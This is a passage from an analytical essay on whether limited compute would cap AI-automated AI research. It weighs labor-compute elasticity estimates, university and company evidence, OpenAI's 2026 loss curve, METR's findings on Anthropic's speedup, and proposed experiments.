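The paper describes the results as similar in every case, but this version's estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and labor weak complements. Its margin of error includes 1, so they could also be substitutes. The finding that they are substitutes therefore depends on how one measures the price of compute.

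Better methods also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of ability, so compute became cheaper than GPU rental prices suggest. Adjusting for this would lower the figure of 2.58 toward 1, but not below it.

The approach also assumes that companies freely choose the cheapest mix of people and chips. If a company can't get all the chips it wants, or can't hire fast enough, its mix will reflect the shortage. Pay and chip use can also influence each other, for example if researchers who use more compute become more valuable and earn more. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers instead of the companies' own pay, and got similar results. Finally, they treat all employees as interchangeable, so their estimates don't show what better researchers could do with the same chips.

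Cunningham and colleagues' paper, to which Whitfill and Wu contributed, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It adds that researchers still don't know whether larger training runs require more experiment compute, the point on which the two versions disagree. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic modeling paper published in October, acknowledges that experiment compute "could be a strong complement" to research labor but leaves the question to future research.

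### What companies' budgets and managers could tell us

Company budgets offer a simpler way to estimate how much extra research labor adds. If a company spends its money as efficiently as possible, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output per 1% increase in that input. Cunningham and colleagues derive this rule and cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. Under the rule, 1% more research labor would add about a third of a percent to output. Doubling research labor would add 26% if r is near 0, and 20% even if r is −1.

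This suggests that the strong claim is false for the first doubling at a leading company. Companies could be wrong about what their researchers add, but they would have to be very wrong for the true figure to be near zero. The budget shares can't show what a tenth doubling would add, because they apply only to small changes from where companies are now.

Cunningham and colleagues would most like companies to run an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labor and compute. That would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labor in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

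The survey would be cheap, but asking about a doubling of labor would reveal little about r. In the earlier example, doubling the company's labor raises output by between 33% and 46% in every row, and few managers can guess that precisely. Asking about a hundredfold increase would distinguish the values of r much better. Output would double at r = −1, rise sixfold at r = −0.2, tenfold near 0 and thirtyfold at r = 0.5. But no manager has run a laboratory with a hundred times the staff and the same chips, so the answers would be speculation.

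### Davidson's case against a tight bottleneck

Without good estimates of r for AI, people have borrowed values from other industries. Davidson's essay for Forethought starts from these economists' estimates, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15. He uses them to calculate a maximum speed for research on today's chips of 2 to 100 times the current pace. With a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, the maximum is about 30 times the current pace.

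Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean the ceiling is above 30 or doesn't exist. One of his reasons is that the borrowed estimates come from situations where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two. Using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase in labor extends the formula far beyond the range where anyone has tested it. This is a good reason to distrust both the low ceilings and the high ones.

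Davidson also points out that most estimates cover short periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce may have nothing for the new workers to do in the first year, but it can reorganize over time. Bottlenecks look weaker in estimates over longer periods, and r near 0 describes long-run growth well. Davidson expects AI researchers to reorganize their own work in days or weeks. But some limits, such as the month a training run might take, don't depend on how the staff is organized.

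Another argument is that a bottleneck limits only a particular way of working, and there are many ways to improve AI. Researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early or improve the software around a model, and progress can continue if any one of these needs little compute. University methods such as RMSNorm and FlashAttention support this argument, but they also suggest a limit, because there is little left to gain once researchers have removed most of the waste from existing software.

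Davidson argues that a shortage of near-frontier experiments does not tightly limit algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is evidence against the elasticity of about zero that Whitfill and Wu found for experiments. But it is weaker than it looks, because scale-dependent methods such as the Transformer can keep raising measured efficiency as models grow, even if researchers find fewer new methods each year.

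Davidson relies most on his judgment about how fast research could go. After talking with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, he considers a maximum below 10 times the current pace implausible and doubts even a maximum below 30 times. He infers his range for r from that judgment, so the range isn't separate evidence about the maximum pace.

The ceilings also depend heavily on a, which he treats as less important and sets at 0.5. If labor accounts for a third of research spending, a should be about 0.67:

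| r | Maximum speed, a = 0.5 | Maximum speed, a = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 3 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 8 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

With the larger weight on compute, r = −0.2 gives a maximum of only about 8, but Davidson thinks the maximum is at least 30. That would require r to be above about −0.12, which is possible but a narrower claim than his range suggests.

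Davidson adds that values of r between −0.2 and 0 give similar predictions until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula only partly supports this. With a = 0.5 and 1,000 times the labor, research speeds up 10-fold at r = −0.2 and 32-fold near r = 0. Both would be enormous accelerations, but they already differ by a factor of three. At 100,000 times the labor, the speedups are 20-fold and 316-fold.

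### Epoch AI's case for one

Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI research probably resembles other industries. It cites the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate of an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to r of about −0.43. With that r and a = 0.5, research on fixed chips could never go more than five times as fast as today. The essay concludes that an acceleration driven only by software would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

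Oberfield and Raval later put the American figure at 0.5 to 0.7, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of AI and labor markets. The study warns that these estimates cover traditional capital, not AI. Factories are also a poor model for research because, unlike a metal stamper without a machine, a researcher without a free GPU can still do useful work, such as finding a flaw in an experiment before anyone runs it. Epoch AI uses manufacturing as a default but concedes that there is "no good estimate of this key parameter" for AI research.

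The essay has two other pieces of evidence. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in both experiment compute and efficiency, each about three to four times a year. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that such patterns may arise because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. But by the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the leading laboratories' staff also grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the total number of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Because both inputs grew together, it's hard to tell what either would have achieved alone.

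Epoch AI also argues that programmers have automated much of their own work, first with better software libraries and then with AI coding tools, without dramatically speeding up research. This argument is less convincing now that METR has found that AI assistance probably sped up Anthropic's research, though Anthropic's compute was growing too.

The best dataset on software research has a similar problem in that it doesn't separate labor from compute. Epoch AI used unusually detailed records from Stockfish, a chess engine that anyone can help improve, to estimate how much faster software improves when research effort grows. It measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes, and each test takes both a person's idea and computer time.

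Erdil (2025) makes the skeptical case most directly in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He expects that multiplying research effort by several orders of magnitude with nearly the same compute and data would lead to shortages of both. He also argues that many important innovations take experiment compute to discover and work only at large scale. He admits that his arguments "are not very strong" and that, if they fail, a software-driven acceleration is about as likely as not.

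The two sides are closer than their essays suggest. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho expects strong bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance to a jump like the software intelligence explosion. Davidson gives that explosion a 10% to 40% chance. Erdil gives about a 10% chance to a milder event, a tenfold acceleration lasting at least a few months within the next decade while the stock of compute no more than doubles. All three think bottlenecks matter and that nobody has measured them well.

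### What universities could add

Universities are useful evidence because they have so little compute per researcher. In the formula, the percentage gain from doubling labor depends only on a, r and the ratio of compute to labor. The invented university sector has a thousandth of the company's chips per researcher. If the company kept its chips and multiplied its labor by 1,000, it would have the same ratio, and another doubling of labor would add the same 41%, 14% or 0.05%.

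Real universities could therefore show what would happen at a company with very abundant labor, at least if the new labor resembled the old. They would also test r much more precisely than companies can. In the example, doubling the company's labor adds 33% to 46%, while doubling the universities' labor adds anywhere from almost nothing to 96%. Actual gaps in chips per researcher are probably smaller than a thousandfold for the best-equipped universities, but even a hundredfold gap would distinguish the cases well, because doubling labor would add 21% at r = −0.2 and 0.5% at r = −1.

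Adding universities to Whitfill and Wu's data would give an absurdly high elasticity. Suppose company researchers get 100 times as many chips as similar academics and earn 63% more, the gap that Akcigit and colleagues found for those who moved. If universities and companies paid the same price for compute, the 63% difference in pay would have to account for the entire hundredfold difference in chips per researcher, which takes an elasticity of about 9. Even a tenfold difference in chips would take an elasticity of almost 5.

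Most academics can't choose their mix of labor and compute. A professor may have a grant that pays for students but not for a cluster. The equation treats every difference in the mix as a choice, so a shortage of compute looks like a preference for cheap researchers. Those figures therefore don't show that universities could easily do without chips.

Comparing university and company output avoids that problem but creates others. Barnett's list has 7 methods from universities and 29 from companies, a ratio of about 0.24. Universities employed 32% of the AI researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' data, or 0.47 times as many as all other employers combined. If each university researcher had a hundredth as many chips as each researcher elsewhere, the formula with a = 0.5 predicts an output ratio of 0.05 when r is near 0. Matching the observed 0.24 requires r to be about 1, which would make labor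 and compute perfect substitutes.

That estimate is also unreliable, because Barnett's list leaves out companies' secret methods. If companies had found and kept secret about 120 more methods of similar value, the same calculation would put r near 0. With about 220 secret methods, r would be −0.2. Barnett looked at only two open models, so neither count of secret methods is obviously too high.

When researchers leave for industry or move to other subjects, universities have less frontier research labor than a headcount suggests. This also distorts the comparison, making r seem lower than it is.

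Borrowed ideas and chips, which helped FlashAttention and Muon succeed, instead make labor look better at replacing compute than it is, because universities get credit for methods that relied on compute they never had. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Following the same universities over time would help isolate the effect of labor. If a department's talent and interests stay about the same while it hires more researchers and buys no chips, any change in its output is more likely to come from the added labor. Such cases may exist, since universities hired many more new AI PhDs in 2024 than in 2022. But universities were also buying chips in those years, so a researcher would have to look for departments where hiring and buying didn't happen together. Companies also kept publishing some of their ideas, which could also have affected university output.

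The list of methods would also have to be much longer. If universities had doubled their researchers without buying chips, the example predicts that the 7 methods on Barnett's list would have become 10 with r near 0, 8 with r at −0.2, and still 7 with r at −1. Chance can easily move a count that small by two or three. Telling the 14% gain at r = −0.2 from no gain would take several hundred university methods.

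## Does the lesson apply to AI systems doing research at frontier companies?

A frontier company that adds enough AI researchers will end up with as few chips per researcher as a university. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. If AI systems did the work of 53,000 researchers alongside an assumed 1,500 people, OpenAI would have 16 chips per researcher, which is the most that one user of Harvard's cluster can have.

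Unlike Harvard, the company could still give 20,000 chips to one promising idea for a month while everyone else waits. It wouldn't have to publish a method and hope that someone with more chips tries it, as the inventors of Muon did. The previous section's formula ignores this advantage because it assumes the percentage gain from extra labor depends only on the ratio of chips to researchers. The total number of chips also matters when small experiments are a poor guide to large models. The university record therefore probably understates how useful extra labor would be at a company.

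AI systems doing research at a frontier company would also start with its private data and its software for running thousands of chips, and they wouldn't need grants or first-author papers. If these differences are the main reason academics fell behind, the academics' record is a poor guide to what the AI systems could do.

In one way, though, the company would be worse off than academics, because at the frontier it would have nobody ahead of it to learn from.

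### How AI researchers differ from academics

AI systems can read papers, write code and analyze results much faster than people, but they can't make a training run finish sooner. Suppose a researcher spends a week planning and analyzing an experiment, and the run takes another week. An AI that does the thinking 50 times as fast completes the cycle in a little over 7 days instead of 14, so research goes only about twice as fast. Running more experiments at once would help, but that takes more chips. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill point out that some discoveries have to come in sequence, so even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes.

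AI systems doing research could use less compute by sharing what they learn. An academic group may spend months on an idea that another group has already tried without success, because failures rarely get published. Copies of an AI system could tell each other about a failed result within minutes. But copies of the same model may have the same blind spots, while a thousand academics who trained in different places might come up with a wider range of ideas.

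A bigger difference could be research taste, the ability to guess which experiments are worth running. If an AI system chose experiments twice as well as people do, a company could learn as much from its chips as it now would from twice as many. We can't learn about this from the university record, because it only shows what happens with more researchers of the usual ability.

Research taste is central to the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Among the model runs that match recent estimates of AI's effect on research, AI systems in the middle run have about as much taste as a median researcher by September 2026, though this is a model result rather than a measurement.

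Unlike academics, AI researchers need chips to run, as well as for their experiments. Suppose the AI doing one person's work has 100 billion active parameters and produces 100 tokens a second. At about two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, or 5% of what an H100 achieves in a large training run. The 53,000 AI researchers would then need fewer than 3,000 of OpenAI's 870,000 research chips. But the imaginary company with 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times as fast as a person, would need 500,000, leaving well under half of the chips for experiments. These numbers are invented, and chips usually run less efficiently when a model is generating text, so the AI researchers could need several times as many. Still, AI labor could grow a great deal before its own use of chips became the main problem.

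### The sudden fall in OpenAI's losses

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that seem to show research speeding up enormously. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity (another name for loss, so lower is better) of OpenAI's models after pretraining. OpenAI measured it on code from its codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms for these scores, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

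In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR, the organization that investigated Anthropic's research. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is so large partly because pretraining had barely improved before, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as productive. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but differed little from it in loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

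Steady growth in compute doesn't explain the change. When compute grows at a steady rate, loss should fall more and more slowly, because each tenfold increase removes the same percentage of a shrinking amount. Unless the measurement is misleading, something about OpenAI's methods, data or training runs must have changed suddenly.

AI systems doing research may have caused OpenAI's recent progress, but there is another possible cause that is more ordinary. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says OpenAI combined two years of human research and also began using chips that it hadn't been able to use well for pretraining. About five or six months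 passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another very large training run. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks anyone who credits AI for the progress should first rule out this explanation.

A rough calculation supports gw. Under the MIT team's formula for Transformers, the 17-fold growth in OpenAI's compute during 2024 and 2025 would cut the removable part of the loss by 23%. If a quarter of GPT-4's loss comes from unpredictability that no model can remove, the extra compute alone would lower the loss from 0.91 to about 0.75. If half does, the loss would fall only to 0.80, about 70% of the way to 0.76. The formula comes from tiny models trained on ordinary text, and training runs don't always grow in step with a company's total compute. But the calculation shows that the loss could have fallen this much without any help from AI researchers.

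Pachocki's forecast also suggests that AI isn't the main cause so far. He wrote that AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. That would be an odd prediction if he thought the avalanche had already started in February 2026.

The measurement has problems too. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the scores account for that. The test also uses OpenAI's own code. If recent models wrote some of that code, later models might predict it easily because it resembles their own writing.

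A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into a more capable model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no matching break for OpenAI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

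Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to Pachocki. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. This makes loss an incomplete measure of progress. It also means that better reinforcement learning can't explain the fall in OpenAI's losses, though it might explain what happened at Anthropic.

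### Did AI labor speed up Anthropic?

METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence about AI labor because the investigators could examine some of the other things that changed. They looked at training compute, headcount, AI use and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

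Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They use METR's figure of a 90% total speedup and its guess that AI causes 80% of that, which makes AI's part 72%. The result therefore depends on METR's guess and is not a second measurement. Its size still surprised the forecasters, because three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

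Davidson draws a more direct lesson about chips in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Anthropic's compute kept growing, but no faster than before, while its research labor began to grow faster. If compute strictly limited progress, the extra labor should have made almost no difference. He concludes that the evidence rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks, but that compute could still limit progress later.

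The distinction matters because Anthropic may have had chips that its researchers weren't using well. If a bus company has 100 buses and 60 drivers, hiring 40 more drivers puts more buses on the road, but hiring another 40 after that does nothing. Lorica reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence that Anthropic isn't about to run short of chips, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how strong the evidence is.

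It's also unclear whether AI has added enough labor to produce such a large speedup. Kwa (2026) argues from the eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic merges that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher can do. This is Kwa's own view, and others at METR disagree.

Doubling labor wouldn't by itself produce a 1.7-fold speedup. Under the formula from the previous section, with a weight of 0.67 on compute, it would take about 5 times the labor if r is near 0 and about 6.5 times if r is −0.2. If r is −1, no amount of labor is enough. The true requirement is probably higher, because some of Anthropic's progress comes from larger training runs, which extra labor doesn't directly speed up. So if METR's guess is right, AI has either multiplied research labor several-fold or improved research in some other way, such as by helping people choose better experiments. If the total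 speedup is only 1.3, which METR wouldn't find surprising, AI's part is about 1.24, which extra labor could produce even if r is −1.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, thinks the speedup may have little to do with AI labor. The pace of OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then held steady. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so nostalgebraist asks why large-scale reinforcement learning couldn't also explain Anthropic's a year later.

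Epoch AI had found the earlier acceleration on three of the four measures it checked. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, a set of coding problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these, which may be why. This fits nostalgebraist's idea that one change in training can double the pace on many benchmarks at once.

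METR partly accepts this. It says that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, and it applies its 80% estimate only to the current pace. If reinforcement learning explains the whole speedup, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new steady rate. If AI labor explains most of it, the pace should increase as the AI improves, at least until compute becomes the limit. Scores from a few more models would help distinguish the two explanations, though reinforcement learning could also keep improving, and then the pace would increase under either one.

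Anthropic has a practical reason to identify what is speeding up AI progress. Its safety policy sets a threshold with two conditions. Progress must reach twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has.

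Even if AI labor did cause the speedup, progress might not keep accelerating on fixed chips. Ho and Whitfill's rough estimate, based on OpenAI's spending and staff numbers, is that doubling all research inputs about doubles the efficiency of AI methods. If only labor grows, and r is near 0, the effect is about a third as large. Each improvement would then lead to a smaller one, and the acceleration would eventually fade. Research could still go much faster than it does today, which is very different from stalling.

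### Agents working with a few GPUs

The contest that led to Muon is closer to a test of labor with limited chips. Contestants have made training 15 times as fast on the same 8 H100s, hardware that a well-equipped university group could use. A new form of attention appeared as late as the 58th record, so contestants were still finding interesting ideas after they had used the easy ones.

AI agents have also entered the contest. METR classified the contributions of people and agents in an April 2026 study, listed in METR's *Notes* (2026). The contest's results are evidence against the view that labor achieves almost nothing with a few chips, but that evidence is limited. The rules limit the hardware for each run, not the number of runs, so contestants can use as much compute as they can afford while looking for an improvement. The list of records also leaves out failed attempts, and agents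 may be reusing ideas from papers or code in their training data.

Most important, a trick that saves ten seconds when training a tiny model may do nothing for a frontier model. Muon did work in Moonshot's much larger models, but people invented it. To show that agents can also find improvements that work at larger scale, someone would have to retest the agents' improvements in larger models, carefully tuning both the old and new methods.

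A few benchmarks also test whether agents can improve training methods. Most either have no human results or compare the agents with only 8 or 40 hours of human work. Their problems are often simpler than those in frontier research. An agent that does well on these benchmarks may know the standard techniques but be unable to improve a training recipe that experts have refined for years.

A university could run a more useful test by giving agents 16 GPUs and a fixed number of GPU-hours for several months, and a similar group of people the same budget. It would need to record every run, including failures. If one agent and a hundred agents found equally good methods, the extra labor would add little. If a hundred found much better ones, the strong claim would be wrong at that scale. A company would still have to check whether the methods worked in its larger models.

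### The experiments Ho proposes

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments instead. One experiment they propose would vary data and methods separately to find out how much progress comes from better data.

Patel and Han (2026) did something close to this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven hours on one H100, six years of better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain, and six years of better models gave a 3.7-fold gain.

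Ho and Whitfill say that a result like this could make a software intelligence explosion less likely. It wouldn't rule one out, because AI systems could also improve data by filtering it, writing new problems or building training environments. Patel and Han's runs didn't cover post-training or companies' private data, and they were too small to show the full benefit of methods that may help more at scale, such as the Transformer's successors.

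Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers. This would remove the biggest problem with studies of academics, which is that better researchers tend to get more chips. Compute would matter a great deal if groups with a tenth as much found only a tenth as many useful methods, but less than most people in the field think if they found nearly as many.

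But varying only compute wouldn't test the strong claim well. The table shows the formula's predictions when compute has a weight of 0.67 and a normal team's output is set to 100%.

| r | A tenth of the compute | A tenth of the compute, ten times the labor | Gain from the added labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 21% | 46% | 114% |
| −0.2 | 19% | 30% | 58% |
| −1 | 14% | 15% | 4% |

The three cases are hard to tell apart in the first column of results, but adding labor to the teams with little compute separates them clearly. The best experiment would vary both labor and compute, as Cunningham and colleagues also suggest. AI agents make this more practical, because a company can give a team ten times as many agents for a month without hiring anyone. The company would have to count the chips those agents use as part of the team's compute budget, or the extra labor would also add hidden compute.

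Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to test how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones. If most of them work, a company could let its AI researchers run thousands of small experiments and use its large runs only for the few most promising methods. If most fail, adding AI researchers would mainly increase the number of methods waiting to be tested in large runs. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few companies can afford this test.

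Frontier companies may already have much of the evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they compare their latest methods with those from a few months earlier. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so most of the measured gain should come from new methods rather than from old ones that work better at larger scale. If he's right, scale-dependence explains little of the progress companies measure, and progress wouldn't slow much for that reason if training runs stopped growing. He asks companies to publish the numbers needed to check this.

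Ho and Whitfill also suggest using historical evidence to check whether progress comes mainly from the laboratories with the most compute or repeatedly from the same researchers, wherever they work. The academics who moved to companies would be a good first group to study.
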